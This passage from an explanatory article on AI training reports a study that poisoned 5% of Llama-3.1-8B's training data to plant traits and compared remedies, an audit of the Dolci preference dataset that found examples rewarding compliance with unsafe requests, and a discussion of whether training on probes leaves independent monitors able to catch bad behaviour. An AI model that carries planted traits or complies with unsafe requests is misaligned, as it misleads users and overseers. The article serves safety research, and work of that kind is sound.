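Here π₀ is the original model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, π* is the trained model's, and β controls how close the trained model stays to the original. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give two equally helpful replies, but people prefer the more cheerful one, so it gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. With β = 0.5, training makes the cheerful reply e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other. If a probe for cheerfulness also scores the replies 1 and 0, training on the reward minus the probe's score keeps them equally likely.

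To test this, Bhalla and colleagues altered 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B to teach it a trait, such as overconfidence or a habit of bringing up goblins. They compared four remedies:

- subtracting the trait's score from the reward;
- adding the trait's direction to the activations during training, like s = +1 in the example above;
- asking for the trait in the prompt during training, and removing the request afterwards;
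- deleting the words that express the trait from the training data.

All four remedies substantially reduced the traits. Deleting words was less reliable for broad traits such as formality, which are spread over a whole reply. The third remedy needs no access to the model's internals, yet Bhalla and colleagues group it with the more consistent ones. So an engineer who already knows which trait to avoid may not need a probe.

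Internals were more useful for predicting what a model would learn from its training data. Bhalla and colleagues examined Dolci, a public collection of preferred and rejected replies, before training on it. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features that were more active in the preferred replies. These differences predicted how the model's own replies would change, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The differences also revealed examples that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and the model scored lower on a safety test after training on Dolci. An engineer who finds such examples before training can remove them, without using a probe in the loss or the reward.

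None of these studies tests Goodfire's proposal to train with one set of tools and audit with another. *Features as Rewards* shows that the same probes kept working, which is encouraging but not an independent check. The Aether review argues that training on internals can be acceptable if some measure unrelated to the training signal remains for validation. How much protection this gives depends on whether the two measures fail on the same cases. Two measures that each miss 10% of bad behaviour will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same cases. The reviewer's group is now trying to measure this overlap.
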